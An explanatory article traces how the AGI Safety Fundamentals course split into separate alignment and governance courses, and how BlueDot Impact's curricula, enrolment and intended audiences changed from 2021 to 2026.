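# The split of AGI Safety Fundamentals into separate alignment and governance courses

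## How did one AGI safety course become two?

AGI Safety Fundamentals was a part-time online course on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, first ran the course in early 2021. A year later it had two versions with separate reading lists. One covered alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The other covered governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and international agreements that might keep advanced AI safe. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that the course's organisers founded in August 2022, took over both and still runs their successors, Technical AI Safety and Frontier AI Governance.

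Almost everything on record about the split comes from the people who made it. They wrote a lot at the time, often frankly about mistakes, but their figures and dates do not always agree.

### The reading group and the first curriculum

In 2020, Cambridge had one regular activity for people interested in AI safety, a discussion group whose members read a paper or blog post and met to talk about it. Attendance stayed low, and the group suited hardly anyone. It was unclear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, and many of them could not follow the conversation and did not come back. Experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas.

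Beginners elsewhere had little other guidance. The usual advice was to read through the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher for a conversation. The posts were in no particular order, with important papers next to half-formed ideas, and the conversations took researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask. Jamie Bernardi, one of the later organisers, had taken this route himself. In *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his old college's magazine, he wrote that he had needed four years to reach the forefront of the field and that beginners badly needed something faster.

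In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of Effective Altruism Cambridge discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a doctoral student at Cambridge and former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. The original plan may have been only to create an onboarding course for the reading group.

The format they settled on has changed little since. Each week participants did about two hours of set reading, then met for an hour and a half in a cohort of about five people with a facilitator who knew the subject better than they did. The readings built on one another, and the weekly meeting gave people a reason to finish them. The organisers took the format from the introductory seminars that effective altruism groups already ran.

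They tried it out from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world signed up, and Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger each led five of them through seven weeks of discussion. The trial was meant to test the readings and to train the ten to lead their own cohorts.

### Summer 2021: a governance variant

Ngo revised the curriculum, and the organisers opened applications for a second round in late May. They already mentioned a possible governance track in the call for applications. Applicants could say whether they preferred it, and those who took it would spend some weeks on governance instead of technical work. When a reader asked what the governance group would study, the reply was a rough, unfinished list of what would replace weeks five to seven.

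The summer round followed that plan. All cohorts began with the same four weeks, and the governance cohorts then switched to their own short reading list for the last three. It was still one course, with more than half of the material shared by all cohorts.

Erwan had expected about 50 applications, but the organisers received several times that many. Their report on the round gives the total as 268 in one place and 258 in another, and one organiser later remembered 230. The organisers thought lockdowns might explain part of the interest, since people stuck at home were looking for things to do online. They accepted 168 participants, most of them outside the United Kingdom, and recruited 28 facilitators.

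Only three of those 28 facilitators focused on policy or governance. The rest came from technical AI safety. Five facilitators led two cohorts each, for a total of 33 cohorts. If only the governance specialists led governance cohorts, at most six of the 33 took the governance variant. This limit is inferred from the staffing, but it suggests that the first governance track was small.

The organisers tried to group similar people into cohorts. They ranked participants and facilitators by their estimate of each person's knowledge of AI safety, expertise in machine learning and career stage, then divided the ranking into blocks of 15 participants and three facilitators. A scheduling program searched for meeting times that would split each block into three cohorts. Some cohorts thrived, but a few, in the organisers' words, "seemed to whittle away to nothing", and the scheduling tool failed altogether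 for people in India.

About 120 participants, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. After the seven weeks, they could also spend roughly ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own. The 83 people who filled in the final survey rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 8.5 out of 10, and rated the readings 7.5. They put their average chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68%, up from 57.5% before the course. These career figures may be unreliable because about half of the participants did not answer, and those who did gave the "before" figure from memory at the end of the course. The organisers waited until then to ask because they suspected that applicants would exaggerate their commitment to get in.

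The published averages do not separate governance cohorts from the others, so they cannot show whether the variant worked. In a few comments, though, participants discussed the material. One felt that some of the governance content repeated intuitions and open questions without conveying much knowledge. Others wanted more on strategy, such as what kinds of people the field would need and when transformative AI (AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution) might arrive. These comments suggest that some participants wanted to study non-technical subjects, and that three weeks of borrowed readings may not have been enough for them.

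### Two tracks from January 2022

Over the autumn the governance list grew into a full curriculum. The organisers credited much of the work to a contributor they named only as Mauricio, who developed it with AI governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Ngo also collaborated. The curriculum came out at the end of November 2021.

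The announcement, *AI Governance Course*, presented the governance course under its own name, AI Governance Fundamentals. The course had eight weeks of readings and facilitated discussions, along with speaker sessions and a four-week final project, and required two to four hours a week. Asked whether it would run again the next year, the author thought it would probably become a regular event but did not want to promise that before seeing how the first run went.

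The third round ran from January to March 2022 and offered both tracks in full. People with a background in mathematics or computer science who were considering technical research could take the alignment track, and people considering a career in policy or governance could take the governance track. Governance participants no longer had to start with four weeks of the general course. Ngo's new alignment syllabus still included one week on governance.

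The organisers now needed two kinds of facilitator, and they expected a shortage. They offered facilitators £800 each for about four hours' work a week, and asked applicants to know at least half of the readings in either curriculum already. Someone who knew governance well could lead a governance cohort without having studied alignment in depth, and vice versa. BlueDot Impact later counted 450 applications and 342 offers of a place for the alignment track alone, at a cost of roughly £440 per student.

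### Why the organisers divided it

The organisers explained the summer variant by saying there had been "some demand" for a governance track, but they gave no figure. Their call for applications had already offered the option, so the idea cannot have come entirely from the application forms, though applicants' answers may have persuaded them to go ahead.

The organisers also said in that call that they expected governance to be open to people from a broader range of academic subjects than technical safety work. Ngo had tried to make the main curriculum accessible too, and the summer round opened with a talk introducing machine learning to those who had never studied it. But participants often finished the course still confused about several central technical ideas, including the difference between inner and outer alignment (roughly, whether a system has learned the goal its training rewarded,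 and whether that was the right goal to reward). Spending an hour on that distinction may not have been the best use of time for someone planning to work in government.

Once there were two full tracks, the organisers put more emphasis on careers, describing each track by the work it might lead to. The governance announcement also gave a reason that had more to do with the state of the field than with the participants. According to *AI Governance Course*, many people were interested in governing transformative AI but had "no scalable introduction to the field" with enough breadth and depth, or with enough about careers. Much the same complaint had led to the original course a year before.

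These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. The lack of an introduction to governance is a good reason to write a governance course, even if everyone takes both courses in turn. The reasons about access and careers also bear on who should study what. None of the reasons is that technical and policy people learn badly together.

Other circumstances probably made a split easier, although the organisers did not offer them as reasons. The fifteen facilitators who answered the survey after the summer round generally thought it important to match participants by expertise. The organisers agreed, and listed studying the readings with people of similar prior knowledge as a strength of the cohort model, though they did not use this to argue for separate tracks. Their ranking of participants also gave heavy weight to machine learning, so a civil servant with ten years' experience of regulation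 could have ranked near the bottom, next to first-year students. A governance track would have given that person better-matched peers. People outside Cambridge were also willing to do much of the writing, which helped.

The organisers do not seem to have found the split a difficult decision. In late 2021, when both tracks were already taking applications, they listed their uncertainties about the programme's future. They asked whether to admit as many people as possible or only the most promising, whether cohorts should meet locally or online, and whether to run a separate programme on the arguments for and against taking AI safety seriously. The list, which they admitted was incomplete, did not include whether alignment and governance belonged in one course.

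### BlueDot Impact and the later dates

The split happened before BlueDot Impact existed, so BlueDot inherited it. BlueDot and Bernardi both date the organisation's founding to August 2022, and BlueDot gives the place as Cambridge. Bernardi had started running the course in 2021, intending to continue his own research, but the courses crowded it out. He, Erwan and Will Saunter founded the organisation because demand was growing, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. The team wanted an organisation that only ran courses, which a general effective altruism group could not be.

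In 2022, the two versions ran in the same months. In 2023, BlueDot ran the alignment course from February to April and the governance course from July to September, each with its own call for applications. From then on, it makes more sense to call them two courses than two tracks.

In the same year, BlueDot renamed the programme's website from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. It announced the change when it opened applications for the 2023 governance course, giving no reason but promising a separate explanation within a week. After training about 3,500 people, BlueDot Impact moved its courses to a single site under its own name, explaining that maintaining several sites had divided its technical resources.

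BlueDot Impact's later accounts of its history make the governance course look younger than it is. In 2025 BlueDot wrote that it had expanded into governance and biosecurity "by late 2024", which strictly gives only a latest possible date but could easily be read as the date the governance course began. BlueDot Impact's *About us* puts the expansion in 2023, which fits the first governance round that the new organisation ran itself. Neither date is wrong as a statement about BlueDot, but the governance variant goes back to the summer of 2021 and the full governance track to January 2022.

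The rounds are also numbered inconsistently. In the organisers' 2021 numbering, the early 2022 round was the third. BlueDot Impact has since called the alignment half of that round the second iteration, perhaps because it left out the ten-person trial. The timeline in *About us* lists only "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" for 2021 and a "first AI safety course" with 400 participants for 2022. If that course is the early 2022 round, BlueDot and its founders have at different times called it the first, second and third, and the timeline omits a summer 2021 course with 168 participants, most of them outside the UK. The 2021 numbering is the safest to use because the organisers wrote it down while the third round was still taking applications.

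## How has the alignment course changed since 2021?

The alignment course still combines weekly reading with small-group discussion, but most of the material has changed. Participants now spend more time on methods that researchers can test on existing AI systems, and less on abstract theory. Governance had a week of its own in 2021 and no longer has one.

### Ngo's syllabus of October 2021

In October 2021, after the programme's first two rounds, Ngo published a revised syllabus for the alignment track starting in January 2022. It began with an optional "week 0" that introduced machine learning through a lecture and group exercises, followed by seven weeks of reading and discussion and then a project.

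Weeks 1 to 3 set out the problem. Week 1 covered what AGI might be and when it might arrive. Week 2 was about misaligned goals, including outer alignment failures, where the AI is trained on the wrong reward, and inner alignment failures, where it learns the wrong goal even though the reward is right. Week 3 covered threat models, or ways misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, and gave an overview of possible solutions.

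The next three weeks were about technical research. Week 4, on learning from humans, covered AI systems that imitate people, learn from people's ratings of their behaviour, or infer what people want from how they act. Week 5 covered task decomposition, in which people break up a task too hard for them to judge into parts they can judge. Week 6 covered interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. It also covered agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents (systems that pursue goals) and how they reason about a world they are part of.

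Week 7 covered governance. Its four core readings add up to 125 minutes, more than for any other week. This is about a sixth of the 725 minutes listed for weeks 1 to 7, though the true share is slightly smaller because some week 4 readings have no listed times.

Nearly half of the week's 125 minutes of reading was one essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the danger that some new technology, not necessarily AI, will prove catastrophic. The other readings were an overview of AI governance, a piece on failures of cooperation and a funder's account of the governance work it had supported. Participants could finish the week with a good idea of why governance might matter without having studied any particular law or policy in detail.

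Ngo kept revising the syllabus and asked readers for suggestions. One former participant pointed out that all the required readings for week 2 now assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals. Before taking the course, this person had never considered that AGI might not have such goals. Ngo agreed that the question was important and replaced one of the readings with part of a report that discusses it.

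### Less governance in 2022, and a choice in 2023

By late 2022, Ngo had given interpretability its own week and moved agent foundations to week 7, alongside governance and a new reading on careers. Only two of the four governance readings remained in the core list, at 25 minutes each. Governance's share of the course, by listed time, had fallen from about a sixth to about a thirteenth.

The separate governance track probably made this easier. Ngo told participants that the remaining readings covered strategy and field-building rather than specific policies, and he referred anyone who wanted to evaluate policies to the parallel track's curriculum. His suggested discussion questions still included how technical work could make governance easier or harder, and when people with a technical background should consider going into policy.

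The technical readings changed at least as much. In 2021, participants learned about inner alignment from a largely theoretical paper. In 2022, that paper was optional, and they read about experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Readings on inferring people's goals from their behaviour also became optional. Ngo replaced them with recent work on language models, including training them to follow instructions from human feedback and using one model to find failures in another.

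The curriculum changed again for the early 2023 round. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a facilitator's notes on the course, lists the readings week by week. Threat models no longer had their own week, and Ngo's readings on the subject were spread over several other weeks. Misaligned goals now took up two weeks, one on rewarding the wrong thing and one on systems that learn the wrong goal. Another two weeks covered scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

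In week 7, each cohort studied governance by default, with about 80 minutes of reading, but could choose agent foundations instead, with about 100 minutes. The governance readings were more practical than in 2021 and included pieces on information security, the computing power needed to train advanced AI, and how governments could monitor AI development. Cohorts that studied governance spent about an eighth of their total listed reading time on it.

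A cohort that chose agent foundations studied almost no governance. The facilitator who wrote the notes preferred governance, but their cohort voted for agent foundations. The only overlap was the piece on failures of cooperation, which had moved from the governance list to the agent foundations list. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023), an archived version of the same curriculum, has separate units for the two subjects and lists the governance reading at 94 minutes.

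The choice also affected people who were not planning technical careers. For this round, the organisers preferred applicants who could go into technical research but expected a quarter to a half of participants to have other backgrounds. Governance may have been the most relevant week of the course for some of them.

### The 2024 redesign

BlueDot Impact did not run the alignment course again until March 2024, when it introduced a new curriculum. Adam Jones, who worked on it, later published detailed reviews of that round and the next.

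By 2024, the learning phase had seven sessions, after a preparatory week and an icebreaker. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) lists sessions on the future of AI, the alignment problem, learning from human or AI feedback, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability (tracing the computations inside a neural network), technical governance and ways to contribute. Participants then did four weeks of project work.

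The session on technical governance replaced the general introduction. It covered technical work that supports governance, such as testing whether a model is dangerous or finding ways to verify that a company is complying with rules. In the later 2024 version of the course, BlueDot Impact described the subject as how to measure and mitigate the risks of deploying AI models. This suited people who might work on evaluations, but it was much narrower than governance as a whole.

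Some wider policy questions came up in the first session, when cohorts acted out a scenario in which a secretive company was about to release an AI system that could do many remote jobs. The participants were the only outsiders who knew, and they had 24 hours to make and carry out a plan. Later, the facilitator announced that North Korea had stolen the model and was threatening to misuse it unless the United States helped it expand its nuclear weapons programme. World leaders now wanted the cohort's advice.

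*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that participants rated the new course's core materials 4.35 out of 5 on average. About 74% attended the last session of the learning phase, compared with an estimated 44% in 2023. The comparison is inexact because BlueDot kept poor attendance records in 2023 and the new learning phase was slightly shorter.

The very low ratings came in roughly equal numbers from people who found the material too easy and people who found it too hard, often about the same reading. Jones concluded that the difficulty was about right and that BlueDot should not split the course by technical skill. The small number of such ratings partly supports this conclusion, but an average can also hide two groups with different needs. Some participants in less technical cohorts struggled with the interpretability readings, while 6% of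 final survey respondents wanted more technical content. Jones added optional technical exercises for the second group.

### Changes in June 2024

BlueDot Impact made two main changes to the curriculum for the next round (BlueDot Impact, 2024). The first was to remove week 0, the preparatory week on machine learning. Participants kept confusing week 0 with the icebreaker, because it had no discussion session of its own and fell in the same week. BlueDot moved the essential material into week 1 and made some of the rest optional.

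The second change was a new session on robustness, unlearning and control. Robustness here means that a model keeps behaving safely when someone tries to make it misbehave. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. AI control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is misaligned. Participants had asked for robustness and unlearning, which were missing from the March course.

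The organisers thought control was slightly out of place in the technical governance week. They had more governance material than they could fit in, so moving control elsewhere freed some space. The extra session brought the learning phase to eight weeks, the same as most of BlueDot's other courses.

Every reading in the new session had an average rating above 4, but Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, wrote that control seemed the least relevant of the three topics and that BlueDot might drop it. Attendance at the last session of the learning phase fell to 67%, from 71% in March (previously reported as 74%), and Jones thought the additional week had probably caused the decline. Interpretability had the highest ratings of any session and also the most complaints, mainly from people who found it too difficult. A few participants and a facilitator thought the governance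 discussions focused too much on the United States or assumed that Russia was a bad actor.

### Should beginners study agent foundations?

The alignment course had dropped agent foundations by March 2024. In an online discussion about course design, someone considering starting a course on the more conceptual side of alignment gave this as one reason. The new course would be for people who already knew the basic arguments, and would give them extra time to try out their own ideas.

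The same discussion also included two arguments for BlueDot's decision. The first was that advanced AI might arrive sooner than people had expected, leaving less time for theoretical work to produce useful results. The second was that most people taking an introductory course would gain little from a week on agent foundations so early, and many might wonder why they were studying it.

In 2022, Ngo had already warned participants that researchers disagreed about how relevant agent foundations was to systems based on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI. BlueDot Impact left the subject out of the June 2024 course, but called it "in some ways" the basic science of alignment in a guide to the omitted subjects. BlueDot Impact also noted there that future AI may not be built like today's, and that the field has no agreed definition of alignment. The guide included links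 for participants who wanted to know more. BlueDot Impact took the same approach for the October 2024 round.

The claim that beginners would gain little is plausible but was a guess. The 2023 facilitator's cohort preferred agent foundations when given the choice, so at least some people on the introductory course were curious about it. Optional reading is also a weak substitute for a session, since Jones found after the March round that few of the optional materials had more than 20 readers.

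### Technical AI Safety

The course is now shorter and has a new name. As of late November 2026, it is free and takes 30 hours, over either six days or six weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's course page, *Technical AI Safety*. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then meet about eight others for a two-hour discussion led by an AI safety expert.

BlueDot Impact divides the material into six units:

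1. The technical challenge of making AI safe.
2. Training safer models, including the choice of training data and ways of teaching a model right from wrong.
3. Detecting danger. Participants study evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it tends to do, and then look at how one AI company tests its models.
4. Understanding AI, mainly through interpretability.
5. Minimising harm, on the assumption that some AI systems will be dangerous or that people will misuse them.
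6. Starting to contribute, with advice on jobs and fellowships.

None of the units is about governance, although the evaluations in unit 3 overlap with what BlueDot used to teach as technical governance. AI control is still taught, despite Jones's doubts in 2024, and BlueDot lists it among the main techniques participants learn about. Agent foundations has not returned as a unit. Projects have also moved to a separate 30-hour course. Graduates who can code can apply, and an expert helps them contribute to safety research or engineering.

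Applicants need to know roughly how developers train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They should understand that progress depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and have a basic idea of gradient descent, the method of adjusting a neural network step by step to improve its results. BlueDot offers a two-hour online course for those who do not know this. It strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first, but does not require it.

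A mid-2026 summary of BlueDot Impact's courses listed the alignment course's intended participants as machine learning researchers, software engineers and "policy professionals who need deep technical grounding". By late November, the course page instead listed researchers, engineers and promising people early in their careers, under the general description "technical people". The page now presents policy as work the course could lead to, such as advising governments or joining an AI company's policy team. People who already work in policy can still apply, since BlueDot encourages applications from anyone who does not quite fit the three descriptions.

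## How has the governance course changed since 2021?

The governance course started as an introduction for people who knew little about the field. By 2026, BlueDot wanted applicants who had already begun engaging with the subject. It had also rewritten the curriculum several times, so that the course compared rival strategies instead of following a single line of policy reasoning.

### The first full curriculum

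The organisers planned for the first full version, in January 2022, to last 11 weeks, so its four-week project presumably overlapped with the last of its eight weeks of reading. No complete syllabus from that round seems to survive. The announcement's author later deleted the outline because most of it was out of date.

A few pieces that the organisers wrote in 2022 stayed on later reading lists and give some idea of the early course. One, as AI Safety Fundamentals summarised it, explained that an organisation might release a dangerous AI system because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it cut corners in the expectation that the first company to release advanced AI would take nearly all the gains. Other pieces explained basic models of international cooperation and how to start a career in AI policy. *AI governance high energy reading group 3*, the notice for a meeting in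 Toronto, described the curriculum as beginner-friendly and made up of short readings, which people could read at the meeting.

A facilitator who led a cohort in early 2022 later estimated, from personal impression, that the reading list alone provided about 90% of the course's value, and advised people to start reading by themselves instead of waiting for the next round. The facilitator thought this advice would hold even if the true figure were 50%, but warned that the discussions and support might have changed since then. Someone else in the conversation with the facilitator complained that the organisers had not updated the curriculum much. On its 2024 course page, *AI Governance Course*, BlueDot wrote that participants "really value" the live sessions, but it was trying to attract applicants.

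### The 2023 redesign

BlueDot rewrote the curriculum for its first governance round, which began in July 2023. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a participant's copy of the reading list, has 40 core entries, nearly half of them from that year. The new version took about five hours a week for 12 weeks, including a weekly question session with an expert.

The first three weeks covered the problem. Participants studied the basics of machine learning in week 1 and read in week 2 about how AI could contribute to accidents, misuse (such as bioterrorism) and conflict between states. Week 3 was about why safety might be hard to achieve even if most developers behaved responsibly. The readings covered AI systems that might learn to deceive people, the difficulty of measuring whether a system is safe, and the 2022 piece on why organisations might release dangerous AI anyway.

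Weeks 4 to 6 followed one line of reasoning, set out in the overview of BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)*. A government could start by regulating the largest AI projects in its own country, perhaps by requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. All four readings for week 4 were from 2023, including a proposal for regulating frontier AI (the most capable models) and a paper on testing models for extreme risks.

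But developers in countries without such rules could still cause damage worldwide. Week 5, on non-proliferation, covered one response, in which a "cautious coalition" of countries would stay ahead in AI and use its lead to reduce the risks. The coalition could restrict exports of advanced chips, improve information security and make it easier for skilled researchers to immigrate. Participants read about the chip industry, computing power as a means of control, and international competition for technical workers.

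Week 6 covered the other response, bringing more countries into the coalition through treaties. Governments would want to check that others were keeping their promises without letting inspectors learn their own commercial or military secrets. Participants therefore read a proposal for detecting large AI training runs by monitoring chips, and an introduction to cryptographic methods that might allow checks without exposing private data. They also read case studies of earlier agreements on technology.

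BlueDot presented non-proliferation and treaties as two approaches to examine. A coalition could try both, but they could interfere with each other. A government that cannot buy advanced chips because of the coalition's export controls may be less willing to trust the coalition's inspectors. The weeks on these two approaches had 200 minutes of reading in total, twice as much as the week on domestic regulation.

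Week 7 covered everything else, with only about an hour of reading. The additional proposals included better governance inside AI companies, a shared international laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and slowing down AI development immediately. Week 8 was about careers, with separate advice on the United States, Europe and China. Participants then chose one of four project tracks, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Foundational concepts to understand AI* (2023). One track, on building the field of AI governance, had its own readings.

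### Technical material and intended participants

The machine learning week took 100 of the 695 minutes of listed reading, or about a seventh. That is slightly more than the alignment course then gave to governance. Governance participants could not swap the week for another subject. They watched videos on neural networks and gradient descent and read Ngo's short introduction to machine learning. The two courses shared some of this material. The University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that both included the same video on how ChatGPT works.

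The course included more technical material later on. In week 2, participants read about AI systems that do what their instructions literally require but not what the designer wanted. The weeks on regulation and treaties included readings on model evaluations, chips and cryptography, because the policies depended on them. For example, a treaty limiting large training runs is of little use without a way to detect those runs.

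*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), one of the careers readings, argues that people often see only two options, technical work on alignment and non-technical work on governance, and overlook technical work on governance. For example, engineers might design devices that count the computations done on a chip, so that an agency could tell who was training a very large model. Others might use satellite images or heat detection to find secret data centres. The reading describes the hardware examples as speculative, and notes that such devices would ideally be cheap, secure and hard to tamper with, and would not reveal private information.

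The essay also covers less exotic work. Information security specialists could protect models from theft, and forecasters could help regulators decide how much computing power should make a model subject to a rule. People who understand AI safety methods could turn them into precise technical standards. In 2022, one expert estimated that the equivalent of only 8 to 15 full-time workers were addressing such problems with a focus on large-scale AI risks. The author later added AI control and model evaluations to the list, both of which BlueDot also taught in the alignment course. Governance participants did not reach the essay until the last week of discussions, which was late for people with technical skills who were unsure whether they belonged on the course.

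BlueDot Impact (2023) named three groups in its call for applications: people with policy experience, people with technical backgrounds who wanted to contribute to governance, and students or others early in their careers. It expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of these descriptions, and planned to group people by their policy expertise.

In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), by contrast, Ngo expected his alignment syllabus to be most useful to people with technical backgrounds. It was therefore less obviously meant for a civil servant who wanted to understand alignment, whereas BlueDot's intended audience for the governance course included software engineers considering a move into policy. On its 2024 governance page, BlueDot advised technical people who wanted to study ways of aligning AI to take the alignment course instead.

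### Existing laws and a five-day version

BlueDot Impact's next curriculum, *AI Governance (2024-2025)*, replaced the sequence of domestic regulation, non-proliferation and treaties with a more general survey, but still has eight units. Participants first learned how AI systems work and what benefits and dangers they might bring, then studied the foundations of governance and the tools available to policymakers. They then covered how AI was governed at the time, governance inside leading AI companies, proposals for the future and ways to contribute.

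The unit on current governance probably reflected how much had happened since mid-2023. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* lists two hours and 20 minutes of core readings, including a survey of AI regulation in 2024, a comparison of national strategies and a report on the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill. Summaries of the European Union's AI Act and China's regulations were optional. BlueDot kept the technical introduction and made it longer. The unit on how AI systems work had two hours and 10 minutes of reading, more than the machine learning week on the 2023 list.

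BlueDot also offered a five-day version in January and February 2025. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* took about 15 hours, with two hours of study and a 90-minute discussion each day. The course left no time for a technical introduction, so applicants needed to know the basics of machine learning already or take a separate introductory course. BlueDot assumed some policy knowledge too, and warned that the course might not suit anyone unsure how a bill becomes a law.

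The fast-track course left out much of the full course's core reading. The unit on policy tools had two hours and 20 minutes of core reading in the full course and 55 minutes in the fast-track. For the unit on proposals, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* in the fast-track lists three core readings, one each on commitments to take precautions if AI reaches certain capabilities, governing computing power, and developing defensive technologies faster. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* in the full course lists the same three and five more, including a paper on international institutions and two proposals against building superhuman AI, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep The Future Human*.

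BlueDot updated the full course in April 2025, after the last fast-track round, so it may not have cut all five to save time. *Keep The Future Human* came out that spring, so the update probably added it. The broader structure seems to predate the update, since the fast-track already had units with the same titles. The public page for the updated course, BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course*, still described it as a course on regulation and foreign policy, the same terms used in 2023.

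By December 2025, the standard governance course took less than 30 hours, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance*. The 12-week version had taken roughly 60 hours, but that included four weeks of project work. Each session had the same mix of reading, writing and discussion as Technical AI Safety sessions have now. BlueDot still wanted policy professionals and technologists, but its third target group was now researchers and analysts who wanted to build a portfolio of work.

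### Frontier AI Governance

BlueDot then gave the course its current name and new units. The course also became longer again. BlueDot listed it as 25 hours in July 2026, but BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* listed about 40 hours in November, over six days or six weeks. Each of the six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion. The total is about the same as the eight weeks of reading and discussion in 2023, excluding the project phase.

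None of the six units is an introduction to machine learning. In unit 1, participants instead learn to judge evidence about frontier AI. By August 2026, the unit covered how evaluations are supposed to make AI safer, the work of the research organisations METR and Epoch, and system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models. As recently as May, the opening readings were about how quickly AI might advance and about theories of governance.

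Unit 2 is about who has the power to act. In BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, participants learn to distinguish legal authority from the staff, access and technical skill needed to use it. They start with an article on a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the article, it is "unclear" whether any law required anyone to report the incident. Participants also read about safety policies at AI companies, upcoming chances to pass laws in the United States, China's use of standards, and what the United Kingdom could do without new legislation.

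In unit 3, participants compare whole strategies. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* includes a report that sorts nine of them by whether governments or private companies would control AI and whether that control would be centralised. The report also rates each strategy on feasibility and on the risks of war, AI takeover and concentrated power. By December 2026, participants began the unit with "Radical Optionality", a strategy for governments that do not know how AI will develop, which was not among the core readings in March.

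Participants then compare two plans in BlueDot Impact's exercise *Face off*. Plan S is an international moratorium on frontier AI development, and Plan A would allow development to continue under verified safety conditions. For each plan, participants look for the step it depends on most and the most serious way it could fail. Both plans were written up by people who recommend Plan A, so BlueDot added a treaty proposal by supporters of a shutdown. Participants who reject both plans must name a shared assumption they think is wrong. In 2023, slowing down AI was one of several subjects in an hour of reading.

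Unit 4 tests these strategies against an intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly speeds up research, including AI research. One reading in BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that states will race for better AI whatever anyone proposes, and suggests that the threat of sabotage by rivals could deter any one country from trying to dominate. According to the course notes, this roughly describes the world already, but sabotage only delays progress and nobody knows where the red lines are. Another reading is a post by Ngo on centralised and distributed agents. The notes apply it to governance, arguing that stronger central oversight could also make abuse of power easier.

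Participants then choose the approach they found most convincing. In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise* on governance under acceleration, they identify the first point at which that approach would fail, try to fix it, and write a page on the drawbacks of the fix. Remembering a list of policies isn't enough to do this well, so a participant who only did the reading would miss more now than the facilitator in early 2022 thought such a participant would miss at the time.

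Unit 5 covers contested questions, such as how to handle models that anyone can download and whether to slow down frontier development. BlueDot was still writing the unit in August, when it marked three of the five questions as work in progress. For unit 6, participants write down what they now believe, choose something to do in the next 30 days and make a six-month plan. Their cohort then looks for the strongest argument against the plan.

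BlueDot Impact has become more selective about who takes the course. In a 2026 blog post, it reported rejecting about 75% of applicants, mostly because they had applied to the wrong course. Some wanted to learn about corporate compliance or bias in hiring software, which the course doesn't cover. BlueDot also looked for people who had already engaged with frontier AI governance and had a specific plan for what to do after the course, and it wrote that it was building "a pipeline into the institutions that govern frontier AI". In 2021, the organisers had wanted to give many more people a way into the field.

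The November 2026 page is more welcoming. It requires no technical qualification or previous BlueDot course, although the blog post had treated AGI Strategy as a prerequisite. It first lists "technical people exploring governance", including engineers, researchers and company founders, then people with experience in fields such as law, diplomacy, national security or journalism, and then those still deciding whether to work in AI governance.

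## Do separate courses keep technical and policy people apart?

Separate courses do keep technical and policy people apart to some extent, because participants get to know each other in weekly discussions with others on the same course. But BlueDot has long accepted engineers on the governance course and some non-technical people on the alignment course, and by 2026 it was sending most newcomers to a shared introductory course first.

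Nobody seems to have published a direct criticism of the split. People have argued for broader teaching in general, and a few course designers have kept the two subjects together, but most of the case against BlueDot's separate courses is inferred from their writing on other topics.

### The case for separate courses

Jamie Bernardi, who ran the Cambridge reading group before he helped run the course, later wrote that "a space for everyone is a space for no-one". He advised course designers to feel comfortable excluding some audiences, and to offer those people something else where they could. His example was the reading group, where the problem was how much people already knew about AI safety. He suggested labelling an event as introductory or stating what people should be able to do beforehand, such as code a neural network. He did not describe any difficulty between technical and policy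 people, so his advice does not directly support separate courses for them. A civil servant and an engineer who are both new to the subject might get on well in the same group.

Bernardi returned to the lesson later in the same essay, in a passage more relevant to the split. He pointed out that teaching someone machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time work, while the course took five hours a week for eight weeks. A student who started without the skills to contribute, such as machine learning or international relations, would still lack them at the end. If 40 hours isn't enough to turn a diplomat into an engineer, it may be better to teach each of them how to use the skills they already have.

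Separate courses might also improve discussions. In the summer 2021 survey, about 83% of respondents felt comfortable contributing to their cohort's discussions, about 11% "kind of" did and about 2% did not. Some of those who held back felt less knowledgeable or more junior than their peers. Others had no strong opinion on the week's topic or found the language difficult.

But organisers can match people without dividing the course. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, Ngo told applicants that they would be grouped with others from similar backgrounds, though everyone on the alignment track would read the same syllabus. So this is an argument for well-matched cohorts, which one large course could also have.

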